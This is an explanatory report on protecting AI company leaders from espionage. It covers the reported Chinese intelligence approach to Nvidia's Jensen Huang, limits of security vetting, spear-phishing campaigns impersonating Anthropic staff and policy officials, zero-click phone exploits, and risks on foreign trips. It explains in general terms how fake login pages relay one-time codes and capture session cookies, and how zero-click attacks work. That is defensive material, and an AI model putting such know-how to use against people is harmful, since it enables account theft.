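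In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about false recruiters who use job offers as a pretext for an approach. The warning is more useful to engineers than to chief executives, because engineers often get job offers from strangers. An engineer at OpenAI allegedly received messages urging him to join a Saudi AI initiative, though nobody has said that the offer was false. A chief executive is more likely to be approached by a customer or an investor, whose company may be genuine.

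### The Nvidia case

The allegations at Nvidia are the closest thing to a public example at the top of a company central to AI. Nvidia makes chips, so its chief executive was valuable to a foreign service for his influence and knowledge of strategy, not for model weights. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) describes Jensen Huang as a key intermediary between Washington and Beijing who helped reverse an American ban on chip sales to China in 2025.

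The New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, had recruited Alice Huang to gather information on NVIDIA's CEO. According to Engadget's summary of the Times' reporting, *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*, the ministry wanted to learn about American plans for AI and hoped she could get him to win permission to sell more advanced chips to China.

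Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, was a television reporter in China before she became a senior executive at Megaspeed. The Singapore company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips in two years, according to Times figures in CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang amid allegations he was target*. In late 2024, a US Commerce Department official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, as if it were going to be shipped elsewhere. Singapore's authorities questioned and released Alice Huang in 2025. American surveillance of her then revealed her close relationship with Jensen Huang, according to HotNews.ro's *Jensen Huang, CEO-ul Nvidia, a fost vizat de un complot de spionaj*, a Romanian summary of the first Times report.

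Jensen Huang later testified that the affair began in late 2024, at about the time of the Malaysian visit, and ended in early 2026. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, partway through that period, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments described in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). From late 2025, Huang denied the affair in internal questioning at Nvidia, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Outlook India's *Jensen Huang Resigns As Nvidia CEO After Affair Allegations And Board Probe*. So somebody at the company had suspicions roughly a year before the public did.

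The Times published its first report on 29 October 2026. Nvidia's spokesperson called the two Huangs' dealings "not unusual or unexpected", and Jensen Huang has since admitted that he had not told the spokesperson about the affair. On 6 November the Financial Times reported that US officials considered the relationship romantic. Soon afterwards Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, confronted Huang at his home, and Huang admitted it.

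On 8 November Nvidia announced that its board was starting an independent investigation "in light of recent reporting" that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. In a message to staff that day, he admitted being unfaithful to his wife but did not name Alice Huang.

The board accepted his resignation on 11 November, the day the Times reported a second affair, and announced it on the 12th. The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026) reported that the company's filing gave no reason. NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that five days later the board's chair, Harvey Jones, said Huang had disclosed personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. The board has therefore never said he left because of espionage. It reinstated him on 23 November.

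In December, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang answered questions from House committee leaders under oath for nearly 12 hours, then testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. He told the senators he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive information, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026).

### Whether she worked for Chinese intelligence

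The public case against Alice Huang comes from the two newspapers and the unnamed officials they quote, as The Tech Portal's *Nvidia board opens investigation after reports that CEO Jensen Huang was targeted* (2026) points out. Their accounts are detailed and largely agree, but nobody has published the intelligence. The Times reported that American agencies had concluded she was passing information to Beijing, but Outlook India says US authorities have not reached a final conclusion. China has called the allegations "groundless speculation". Reuters could not reach her for comment.

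The most specific claim came on 22 November, when The Times reported that Alice Huang had been in contact with an officer of the Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 until autumn 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang had contact with China spy agency during Nvidia boss affair* (2026). The Times also reported evidence that her business partner, Kang Wei, often introduced as her husband, worked with the same agency.

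If those dates are right, the contact began some months after the affair did. This fits a suggestion in NPR's *What's a Honey Trap?* by Isaac Stone Fish, who runs a business intelligence firm focused on China, that the ministry could have approached her after learning about the affair. But American agencies may have missed earlier contact, so the dates don't rule out that the ministry arranged the affair.

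Desmond Shum, a Hong Kong businessman who once moved in China's elite circles, doubts that she is a professional spy. He told NPR that she looks more like a "white glove", a front for other people's large commercial deals, and that her deals might have protected her from the ministry. She posted photographs of country clubs and foreign resorts on social media, which he thinks a spy would not do.

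Shum's point about the photographs is a good reason to doubt that she was a trained officer, but it does little to rule out that she passed on information. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency officer, told NPR that China gathers intelligence through ordinary citizens, and that a 2017 law requires them to cooperate. A businesswoman who answered an official's questions about her famous friend might not have thought of herself as a spy, and would have had no need to change her habits online.

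### What nobody has shown

Nobody has shown that Nvidia lost any secrets. The board said it had no reason to believe any had been lost, but it said this on the day it opened its inquiry, before the inquiry could have found anything.

Alice Huang had unsupervised access at least once in China to Jensen Huang's phone and laptop, which held sensitive business information, according to a House committee statement cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s new revelations on affairs expose security blindspot* (2026). Jensen Huang testified that he had no reason to believe anything was done or taken. His testimony is only mildly reassuring, because a competent person could have copied the phone without giving him any reason to suspect it.

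Nor has anyone shown that Alice Huang changed a decision. Jensen Huang lobbied for chip sales to China in 2025, during the affair, and got some of what he wanted. But he would probably have lobbied anyway, given how much business was at stake. According to Observer, customers based in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, about 8 percent of its revenue. Nvidia also stopped selling to Alice Huang's company, Megaspeed, during the affair, so if she was trying to protect its supply of chips, she failed.

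In the one reported request for a favour, Teter told House committees that she had asked Jensen Huang for a job in government relations for Nvidia in China while he was there with President Trump, according to a congressman's account in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment. The job would have given her a reason to ask what Nvidia was telling both governments, which an intelligence service would want to know. However, Megaspeed says she left the company in 2025, and the trip was in 2026, so she may simply have wanted work.

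### How common seduction is

In 2025, press articles claimed, based on a few interviews, that foreign spies were seducing people in Silicon Valley on a wide scale. The interviewees may well know of real cases, but they cannot say how many relationships in the area have nothing to do with spying, so their accounts are weak evidence that the practice is widespread.

Former CIA officers and other US officials told NPR that the Ministry of State Security routinely tries to recruit women, and occasionally men, for honey traps, which use a romantic relationship to gather intelligence. Yossi Melman, an Israeli journalist who writes about intelligence, said Mossad now uses them less because hacking is more efficient. Former American officials said the United States prefers to offer money or appeal to people's beliefs. These accounts don't show how often honey traps are used against AI companies,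 and the Nvidia allegations add only one disputed case.

A company that took the 2025 claims at face value might start treating its leaders' Chinese friends as suspects. That would be unfair to nearly all of them, and it would miss a friend of any other nationality who was cultivating a leader.

### Whether vetting could have found the affair

Vetting a leader on appointment cannot detect cultivation that begins years later. Repeating the checks during the leader's tenure gives officials more chances to detect it, though they may still miss it.

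In 2019 the US Department of Energy gave Huang a Q clearance at Los Alamos National Laboratory, allowing him access to highly classified nuclear information. The department's laboratories use Nvidia's chips in supercomputers that simulate nuclear tests. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang’s security clearance that helped him access US’s nuclear secrets, revoked* (2026) reports, citing CNN's sources, that a Q clearance generally lasts five years before a new investigation. According to those sources, officials reassessed Huang's status in March 2026, when he joined the president's science and technology council, and the government has recently revoked his clearance.

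| Date | Opportunity to discover the affair | Stage of the affair |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Department of Energy clears him | Years before it began |
| 2024 | A new investigation would normally be due | Began late in the year |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Under way |
| Late 2025 | Huang faces internal questioning at Nvidia | Under way, but he denied it |
| March 2026 | Officials reassess his clearance | Over, or nearly over |

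The 2019 investigation could not have found the affair, because it had not started yet. A new investigation in 2024 might also have come a few months too early. Continuous vetting would probably not have helped either, because automated checks look for things like arrests and debts, and a chief executive's flight to Asia to meet a customer's executive looks like ordinary business travel.

March 2026 was the best opportunity. The standard government form asks about foreigners with whom the applicant has ties of affection and has had continuing contact in the past seven years, so an honest answer would have included Alice Huang, even if the affair was over. It is unclear whether he filled in that form for the reassessment.

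Officials may not have needed him to tell them. According to HotNews.ro, the Times reported that Trump had learned of the intelligence agencies' findings about a year before the story appeared, which would be several months before the reassessment. He still joined the council, even though the government's files apparently contained the answer. Supporters of vetting cite access to such files as the government's advantage over a company board. Either the officials reassessing him never saw the findings or they saw them and carried on. Better procedures could fix a failure to share information, but a decision to proceed despite the findings would be much harder to fix, especially at a company whose leader is on good terms with the president.

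### Whether he would have reported it

People with security clearances have to report continuing close ties with foreign nationals. David Laufman, who once ran the Justice Department's counterintelligence section, told Bloomberg that Huang was obligated to disclose the relationship while it was going on. Huang says his lawyers advised him otherwise after the story broke. He has not said whether he told them the relationship was romantic. It is also unclear whether his clearance was active throughout the affair, since he told senators he did not know if he still had one.

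House members who questioned Nvidia's Huang said he had not known that his clearance required him to disclose relationships with foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets*. He also said other people had filled in his forms. If ignorance was the whole problem, someone could fix it by reading the leader the questions once a year, without his assistants present.

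But when colleagues at Nvidia apparently asked him directly, he denied the affair. He might have answered differently on a federal form, because lying on one can be a crime and lying to a colleague usually isn't. Still, he was hiding the affair from his family as well as his employer, and people are less likely to comply with a reporting duty when they have several reasons to keep a secret.

People whose job is to catch spies have kept such secrets too. The FBI paid Katrina Leung, a Los Angeles businesswoman, $1.7 million in the 1980s and 1990s to spy on China, according to NPR. She had affairs with two FBI agents, and the bureau later concluded that she was a double agent. A reporting duty did not make the agents disclose the affairs, so it is unlikely to work reliably on chief executives.

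A reporting duty can still be useful after the fact. Officials who cannot prove that a leader gave anything away can still prove that the leader failed to report a relationship, and can withdraw the leader's clearance on that ground alone. But losing a clearance is mostly an embarrassment for a leader whose company does little classified work.

### The warning he says he never got

Security services sometimes warn the people they believe are targets. In the 2010s, the FBI told Eric Swalwell, a California congressman, that it thought Christine Fang, a political fundraiser close to him, was a Chinese spy. She went back to China, and he denied doing anything wrong.

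Huang told Congress that he never received a defensive briefing about Alice Huang, and the newspapers' sources say the same. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reports that Trump and selected officials knew about the reported romance before Trump took Huang to Beijing in 2026. If these accounts are right, Nvidia was wrong to be confident that the government would warn it of such a threat.

The Times reported that Trump took no action because he worried about Nvidia's sales, the stock market and trade relations with China. Investigators may have had a better reason not to warn Jensen Huang. They were looking into chip smuggling at Megaspeed, and if he had repeated the warning to Alice Huang, she could have stopped using the communications they were monitoring.

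It is unclear how much a briefing would have achieved. If officials reached their conclusions in autumn 2025, the affair had already lasted about a year and had only a few months left. Huang also had some warning by then, because his own company had stopped selling to hers over fears that the chips were going to China, but he kept seeing her. Eftimiades told NPR that everyone knows about honey traps and nobody thinks it will happen to them. General training probably does little for this reason, and a warning with a named person and specific evidence might do more.

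The events of November 2026 give that some support. In late 2025, when his questioners may have had only suspicions, Huang denied the affair. A year later, after a newspaper cited US officials, Teter confronted him and he admitted it. The growing scandal may also have worn him down, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that officials should consider briefing a second person, such as the general counsel or an independent director, because a leader who is warned alone can keep the warning secret.

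If officials briefed a colleague, they would be telling the leader's employer about his private life based on intelligence that may be wrong, and he could not easily defend himself against evidence he is not allowed to see. If they told him first and gave him a week to tell the board himself, he could at least explain it in his own words.

### Checking the people a leader meets

A company could run background checks on new contacts who approach a leader instead of investigating the leader, but some leaders meet too many people for this to be practical. Nvidia's spokesperson said that Huang talks to thousands of customers' executives a year.

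Suppose a hypothetical leader meets 2,000 people in a year, two of whom work for an intelligence service. A check that catches both but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would produce about 100 false alarms, and her staff would soon stop reading the results. If the company instead checks only the 20 people she often sees alone, one of whom is a spy, the same check would flag the spy and, on average, about one innocent person. A security adviser could look into both in an afternoon or two.

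A leader's assistant could draw up most of that list of 20, but would miss anyone the leader is hiding from her family.

A company can do better by acting on what it already knows. When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, it could have told senior staff not to meet Megaspeed's executives alone and to report any personal ties to the general counsel. Huang would have had a clear instruction about one company instead of a vague duty attached to a clearance he had half forgotten. He might still have ignored the instruction, but he could not have claimed to be unaware of it.

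Nvidia has since announced a chief compliance officer and set up what Huang called a global intelligence organisation with experienced former intelligence staff. These people could recognise a suspicious customer sooner. Whether they would question the chief executive about the people he meets socially depends on whom they report to.

### What the board's inquiry could settle

The inquiry continues despite Huang's return, according to ABP Live's *Jensen Huang Is Back As Nvidia CEO*. Its lawyers can examine company records and interview staff, so they should be able to find out whether Megaspeed got chips sooner or on better terms than similar customers, and who decided to stop selling to it. They could also learn who questioned Huang in late 2025 and whether any director heard about it. If he hands over the phone and laptop he left with Alice Huang, specialists may find signs of tampering,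 though finding none would not prove that nobody copied the data.

A finding that Megaspeed got special treatment would be the first real evidence that the relationship affected the company. A finding that it got none would weaken the claim that someone used her to influence Nvidia's sales, but it would be weak evidence about what Huang told her in private.

Huang told House members that he regularly deleted messages, including some with Trump, so part of the record may be gone. The board's independence is also open to doubt. Outlook India describes the board as dominated by his longtime investors, business partners and friends. When the directors reinstated him, they said his return posed no risk to national security, although their own inquiry was unfinished. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that they cited input from senior US officials, and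 that Trump said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. However, an intelligence operation can succeed against a leader who has broken no law.

The board's lawyers could establish that Nvidia lost nothing, but without the government's intelligence files they might still not know who Alice Huang was working for.

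## Can phishing and phone compromise be stopped without vetting?

A spy can steal a leader's messages without befriending her, by sending her a fake login page or by hacking her phone in a way that works even if she makes no mistake. Both methods work as well on a loyal leader as on a disloyal one, so they are a good test of whether protection is enough without vetting.

### How spear-phishing works on a senior person

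A spear-phishing attacker usually studies what the target works on and whom she knows, then writes to her posing as someone she would want to answer. The first message may contain nothing harmful. Once she replies, the attacker sends a link that is supposed to open a document but leads to a copy of a login page she uses every day. If she types in her password, the attacker gets it. Other attackers send a file that installs malware, which lets them control the computer.

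Leaders are hard to protect from phishing because they have good reasons to answer strangers. An engineer can ignore an unexpected email from a minister's adviser, but a chief executive who ignores a real one may lose a deal. She may also be reading it on a phone between meetings.

An executive's assistants often see a phishing message before she does. Their job includes opening attachments from strangers, and they may also have access to her calendar and board papers. Suppose, hypothetically, that eight people can get into her mailbox and each has a 5 percent chance of falling for a well-written message. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34 percent. If the company limits access to two people, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

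Personal accounts are another weak point, since the company's security team cannot monitor them and may not know they exist. In March 2016 attackers used a phishing email to get into the personal Gmail account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. An aide had asked a technician about the email, and the technician replied that it was legitimate. He later said he had meant to write the opposite.

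### Emails to staff at an AI company in 2024

In May 2024 a group of hackers emailed fewer than ten people, who all seemed directly connected to one leading American AI organisation. The security company Proofpoint, which calls the group UNK_SweetSpecter, did not name the organisation. The sender claimed to be having trouble with an AI tool and said the details were in an attached file, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). Opening the file would have installed malware.

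That October, OpenAI disclosed that the same group had emailed some of its employees in May, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The month and the malware also match, so the two companies were probably describing the same campaign. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), a "credible source" had tipped off the company. Its security team then contacted the employees it thought the group had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their work inboxes.

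The group had also emailed employees at their personal addresses, where OpenAI's own filters would not have checked the messages. OpenAI described the whole attempt as a failure but did not explain what stopped those emails.

Proofpoint thought the group probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, and noted that it had shown an interest in reaching "technical personnel". This is slight evidence that engineers matter more, because the hackers could have written to anyone at the organisation but were looking for its technical staff. The evidence covers only one group and one month, though, and OpenAI did not say what jobs the employees held.

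### The false Anthropic employee

In 2026 another group linked to China, which Proofpoint calls TA419, targeted AI policy experts. Proofpoint published its findings at the start of October in *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method.

In February the group posed as a senior employee of Anthropic and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude. From 8 July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science and technology office, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. The emails invited people to join a nonexistent AI policy committee or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls.

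Anyone who replied got a link to an imitation of Microsoft's file-sharing service. The imitation passed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft's real servers, including the one-time code that many people use as a second check after their password, so the code didn't protect the account. When the login finished, the attackers could capture the session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a browser logged in, and use it to open the account themselves.

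The campaign seems to have targeted fewer than ten people at a small number of organisations, according to NDTV Profit's *Chinese Hackers Posed As US AI Experts To Target Policy Researchers*, which relays Reuters. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a centre on media, technology and democracy. He noticed small inconsistencies in an email from someone posing as Parker, asked others in the field about it and worked out that it was fake. The real Parker knew of one other person who had received such a message.

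*Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, reports that specialists had found no confirmation of a successful break-in but warned that the full campaign might be larger. According to Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, Proofpoint linked the group to China by its malware, servers and choice of targets. The choice of targets is the weakest evidence, because other governments would also like to know what Washington plans to do about AI. China has consistently denied hacking.

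None of these campaigns is confirmed to have compromised an AI company's leader. The 2024 emails went to people connected with an AI company, and the 2026 emails went to policy experts outside AI companies.

### Borrowing a leader's name

TA419's February email is still relevant to leaders because the attackers used a senior AI employee's identity to target somebody else. They needed only a name the analyst would recognise and a subject he or she would want to discuss. Since they didn't have to break into Anthropic, better login security there would have made no difference, and the think tank had to provide the defence.

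Attackers can also imitate a whole company. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a three-day campaign in April 2026 that used emails about Claude accounts, apparently from Anthropic, to try to collect people's logins. Such emails suit a large number of ordinary customers. An attacker targeting only a handful of people can instead pose as a senior employee, make a personal request that they would be flattered to get, and take the time to write each message carefully.

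A stolen account is more dangerous than an imitation. Attackers who controlled a chief executive's real account could reply in an existing conversation with a minister's office, from the right address and knowing what was said the week before. Engler caught the false Parker partly because some details were slightly wrong, and a message from Parker's own account might not have had those errors.

Attackers can also use one stolen account to help compromise another. A policy expert's mailbox may hold messages from AI executives and officials that reveal their private addresses and the subjects they care about. An intelligence service that could not reach a chief executive directly might start with an analyst who advises her. Proofpoint has not reported that TA419 did this, and it interpreted the campaign as an effort to learn about American policymaking.

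### Zero-click attacks

A zero-click attack compromises a device without its owner doing anything. Phones process an incoming message before anyone looks at it, for example by unpacking a picture or updating a contact's name. If the software that does this has a flaw, a specially made message may let the sender take control of the phone. Training does not help, because the owner has nothing to notice or refuse. An encrypted messaging app does not help either, because an attacker who controls the phone can read what its owner reads.

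Attacks of this kind are well documented, though not against AI leaders. In 2019 WhatsApp sued the Israeli spyware company NSO Group, alleging that its software had infected 1,400 devices. The targets included journalists, activists, lawyers and officials. The two cases closest to this subject are both disputed.

#### iVerify's crashes

In June 2025 the phone security company iVerify claimed to have found signs of zero-click attacks on iPhones in the United States and the European Union. The owners had ties to governments, political campaigns, media organisations and AI companies. The flaw was in a feature that lets people update the name and photo their contacts see. iVerify's technical report, *What's in a (Nick)name*, explains that a rapid series of updates could make one part of the messaging software change data while another part was reading it. That would crash the software, and a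 skilled attacker might be able to use the crash to break into the phone.

iVerify had examined crash data from nearly 50,000 devices. In a blog post, iVerify (2025) said that it believed someone had targeted six phones. Four showed the pattern associated with the flaw, and two showed what the company called clear signs of successful exploitation. The technical report is more cautious, expressing only "moderate confidence" that an attacker had got into at least one phone. On that phone, message attachments had disappeared 20 seconds after a crash. An attacker might have been removing evidence, but iVerify accepted that the owner might have been deleting messages in bulk.

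Apple rejected the claim. According to Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* (2025), Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, said the company's own data pointed to an ordinary software bug, which it had fixed, and that it knew of no credible sign of an attack.

Much of iVerify's case depends on the crashes appearing only on the phones of people whom spies might want to watch. This evidence is weaker if such people made up a large share of the sample. Four random crashes would all occur on their phones about once in 10,000 times if they owned a tenth of the phones, but once in 16 if they owned half. A company that sells phone security probably has an unusual number of customers who worry about being spied on. iVerify also defined the category broadly, including people whose business interested the Chinese Communist Party, which makes a coincidence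 more likely.

The best evidence for an attack is that Apple itself sent a warning to a senior EU official about a month after the official's phone crashed. Apple sends these warnings to people it thinks spyware has targeted. But the warning could have concerned a different attack, and it would be weak evidence about the other phones. Both companies also have a financial interest in whether the phones were attacked, since iVerify sells protection against such attacks and Apple sells the phones.

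The evidence is even weaker for AI companies. iVerify has not publicly identified the phones' owners, and Axios mentions only one AI company, without naming it. The phone's owner there could have been a chief executive or a junior engineer.

#### Jeff Bezos's phone

The other case involves Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. In 2018 he exchanged numbers with the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, at a dinner in Los Angeles. Weeks later a video file arrived from the prince's WhatsApp account, and Bezos's phone began sending out vast amounts of data, according to investigators cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Saudi crown prince sent Jeff Bezos a video file* (2020). FTI Consulting, which Bezos had hired, concluded with "medium to high confidence" that the prince's account was involved in hacking the phone. The Saudi embassy denied it. MIT Technology Review's *UN calls for investigation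 of Saudis allegedly hacking Jeff Bezos* reported that UN human rights experts had called for an American investigation.

Several outside specialists, however, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Daily Herald, that the evidence did not show with certainty that anyone had hacked the phone, let alone how. CyberScoop reported that FTI might have good reasons for thinking data had been stolen, but that many experts still wondered who had done it and how. In December 2021 the FBI said it could not find proof that Saudi Arabia was responsible.

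The timing of the outflow is suspicious, but phones also send large amounts of data for ordinary reasons, such as backing up videos. Even if the file carried malware, it is unclear whether Bezos had to open it, so this may not have been a zero-click attack.

Delay weakened the evidence in both investigations. According to Fortune (2020), an unnamed intelligence official advised Bezos's security adviser to have the phone examined in February 2019, about nine months after the file arrived. iVerify said that, between its warnings and its examinations, it lost data that might have settled the question. A company that wants to know whether anyone has hacked its chief executive's phone should examine it regularly, and within days of anything odd. The executive may dislike this more than having guards, because the examiners could see what is on the phone.

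### What each defence stops

No single measure covers both false login pages and zero-click attacks.

| Defence | What it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware login key or passkey | Theft of a login through a false page | Malware on a device that is already logged in; a helpdesk that resets the login for an impostor |
| Restricted phone mode | Some attacks through messages and web pages | Flaws in features that stay switched on |
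| Prompt software updates | Attacks on flaws the manufacturer has fixed | Attacks on flaws it does not know about |
| Separate devices | The spread of one compromise to everything she has | An attack on the device that holds the board papers |
| Call-back check | Unusual requests from an imitated or stolen account | Requests that seem too ordinary to check |

A hardware login key is a small device that proves who its owner is when she logs in. A passkey does the same and can be stored on a phone or computer. Both work only at the web address where she registered them. A fake Microsoft login page has a different address, so it receives nothing from them to pass on to Microsoft. Proofpoint recommends this kind of login to organisations that TA419 might target, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*.

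Attackers can get around a security key by using whatever the company allows when a key is missing. If a chief executive's account still accepts a password and a one-time code, an attacker can ask her for those instead. If the helpdesk gives a new login to anyone who sounds like a chief executive, the attacker can call and impersonate her. She needs two or three keys, no weaker way to log in, and a helpdesk that makes her prove who she is. Her assistants need keys too, as do her personal accounts and her husband's.

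Restricted phone modes, such as Apple's Lockdown Mode, turn off or limit features that attackers have used. iVerify's chief operating officer told Axios that Lockdown Mode would probably have prevented the infections his company suspected, but iVerify wrote in its technical report that it could not verify whether the mode affected the flaw. Lockdown Mode is still worth using because it leaves attackers fewer features to try. However, it is somewhat inconvenient, and a leader may switch it off the first time a customer's attachment won't open.

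Separate devices limit what an attacker gets. A chief executive can hardly refuse to give a crown prince her number, but she can give him the number of a phone that she uses only for people outside the company. If a message from him compromises that phone, the attacker gets her conversations with other outsiders but not the board papers. Those conversations could still be valuable, since some of the outsiders are ministers. A separate phone for travel abroad limits the loss in the same way. The separation fails if she forwards a video from the prince to her main phone.

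Call-back checks need to work for outsiders too. Engler found out about the false Parker by asking around. A company could make this easier by giving ministries, investors and think tanks a number to call when they get an unusual request in a leader's name. Outsiders need the number in advance and must place the call themselves, because attackers can put their own number in an email and use software to imitate a leader's voice. A good rule would cover requests for documents, payments, logins and introductions. That rule would not have covered TA419's first emails, which asked only for a reply.

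The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published similar advice in December 2024 for "highly targeted" people, meaning those in senior government and political posts. It recommended phishing-resistant logins, encrypted messaging, prompt updates and, for iPhone users, Lockdown Mode. An AI chief executive doesn't fit that description, but the advice is public and she can follow all of it without a clearance.

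### What vetting would add

Vetting examines debts, foreign ties and past conduct, none of which affected whether TA419's false login page worked or whether an iPhone mishandled a series of name updates. If officials had vetted every recipient of the 2024 and 2026 emails, the emails would still have reached the same people and been just as likely to succeed. Leaders need login keys regardless of their debts or foreign ties.

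Vetting might slightly help a phisher, because anyone who stole a leader's completed forms could use the personal details in them to write her a convincing message.

Character checks matter for the people who run the chief executive's devices. An administrator who can reset her login or install software on her phone can get around most of the defences in the table without deceiving anybody. A company should therefore vet these few technicians carefully, but their access is not a reason to vet the chief executive.

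Supporters of vetting have a better argument, which is that a cleared leader could receive classified warnings and would have to follow stricter rules.

Public evidence suggests that useful warnings often reach people without a clearance. OpenAI's tip in 2024 came from a source with its own security team, and OpenAI contacted employees in response. Apple warned the EU official directly. Proofpoint published its findings on TA419, but at least seven months after the February email. An intelligence agency might know about a campaign while it is still going on. It might also know that a foreign service can get into a particular phone in a way the manufacturer has not discovered. Officials would be reluctant to explain that to someone without a clearance, because it could reveal how they found out.

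Officials could still tell the chief executive to stop using her phone without explaining the flaw. The company's head of security needs the explanation most, and can replace everyone's phones by the evening. The government could therefore clear the head of security and not the chief executive. This fails only if she overrules her head of security, and if she does that regularly, a classified briefing is unlikely to solve the problem.

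The argument about stricter duties is harder to judge. The existing reporting rules might not require a cleared leader to report a fake invitation to a policy committee sent to her private email. Going through the clearance process also does not seem to have made Nvidia's Jensen Huang careful with the phone and laptop that he reportedly left within Alice Huang's reach.

A government could write better rules that require cleared leaders to use login keys, keep company business off personal accounts and report suspicious messages within a day. A board could put the same rules in a chief executive's contract. The government's rules would have an advantage where a founder controls the board, because directors she can replace are unlikely to punish her for using her own laptop, but officials could withdraw her clearance.

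## What goes wrong on trips to negotiate with foreign governments

A hardware login key works as well in Riyadh as in San Francisco, so a chief executive should follow the same phone rules abroad as at home. But when she is at home, a foreign intelligence service has to get past a border, a phone network and an office door that its government doesn't control. She loses that protection when she travels to that government's country to negotiate.

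*Foreign Travel Vulnerability*, published by the Defense Security Service (now DCSA), explains that foreign intelligence services have better access to people who visit their country and face no restrictions on what they do there. *Secure Innovation* (2023), advice for technology companies from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that national security laws can also give a government access to data that a company stores in its country or sends through it.

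In a negotiation with a foreign government, the business partner and the spy may both work for that government. A minister may sincerely want a data centre while a colleague in the security service wants to read his visitor's laptop, and the visitor can't tell whether the two of them talk. The minister has a reason for restraint, since he could lose the deal if she discovered the spying, but she is unlikely to find out what happened in a hotel room that his government had days to prepare. *Counterintelligence Tips*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, warns of this risk even from friendly governments.

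### From the invitation to the debriefing

The host usually chooses the city and dates, and often the hotel. Before a company leader accepts an invitation, her staff should ask whether the meeting could be in a third country, and whether a deputy who knows less could go instead. The UK government's *Overseas travel advice* suggests that organisations book through a reputable company and make sure they can look up where each traveller is due to be. Only a few people should have access to that record, as with her calendar.

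The host government learns from an executive's visa application when she is coming and often where she will stay. She can't avoid disclosing this, and lying on the form would give officials a legal reason to hold her. While the visa is pending, the company can have a local lawyer look for disputes that might make officials want to hold her, such as a tax claim or an investigation of a subsidiary.

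A border official may ask an executive to unlock her laptop, and if she refuses, she may have to go home without the meeting. ODNI tells travellers to assume that a device is compromised once a customs official has demanded to examine it. She should therefore travel with a loan laptop and phone that hold only what the trip requires, and use a loan account that can't reach other files, so that an official can't make her open them. For high-profile events, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Device security for travel and telework abroad* recommends travel devices that connect only to a separate part of the employer's network.

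If each trip carried a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) that someone tampered with an executive's laptop, the chance of tampering at least once in twelve trips would be about 46 percent. That could expose a year of board papers if she carried her everyday laptop, but should expose only the documents for one negotiation if she carried a loan laptop that technicians wipe after every trip.

In 2014 the Russian security company Kaspersky described the best-known hotel attacks, by a group it called DarkHotel. The group had spent years targeting business travellers, including chief executives, in luxury hotels in Asia. When a guest joined the hotel Wi-Fi, a message offered an update to a familiar program, and accepting it installed spying software. The attackers seemed to know when their targets would arrive and leave. *Traveling with Technology* (Chabinsky, 2017) mentions public reports of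 governments taking over devices through hotel Wi-Fi. Modern devices check updates more strictly, but a company leader should still install every update before leaving, accept none on the road and stay off the hotel network, because these precautions take little effort.

Her room is a risk even if she never connects to anything. ODNI warns that hotel staff, drivers and guides may be working for an adversary, and that hotel safes are never secure. She should carry her devices or leave them with a colleague who stays with them. Jensen Huang's case suggests that a friend is not a substitute. Another edition of *Foreign Travel Vulnerability* warns that intelligence services in some countries may record everything visitors do in their rooms and use the recordings to plan later attempts to recruit them. Rules about devices don't help with that, so she has to behave in her room as if the minister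 were watching.

At the meeting, people have a good excuse to ask the executive questions. An FBI brochure for business travellers quotes a 2003 report to Congress, which said American scientists were vulnerable to "simple approaches by foreigners trained to ask the right questions". She should not meet officials alone. A second person can take notes, remember what she promised and interrupt when the conversation drifts off topic. The company should also bring its own interpreter, because one supplied by the ministry will understand every aside between colleagues.

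The executive also needs written limits before she leaves on what she may volunteer, what she may confirm if asked, and what she must refuse to discuss. Refusing is much easier with a rehearsed sentence, such as an offer to have her office reply next week. The limits matter most after the formal session, when the host suggests a quiet drink without the staff.

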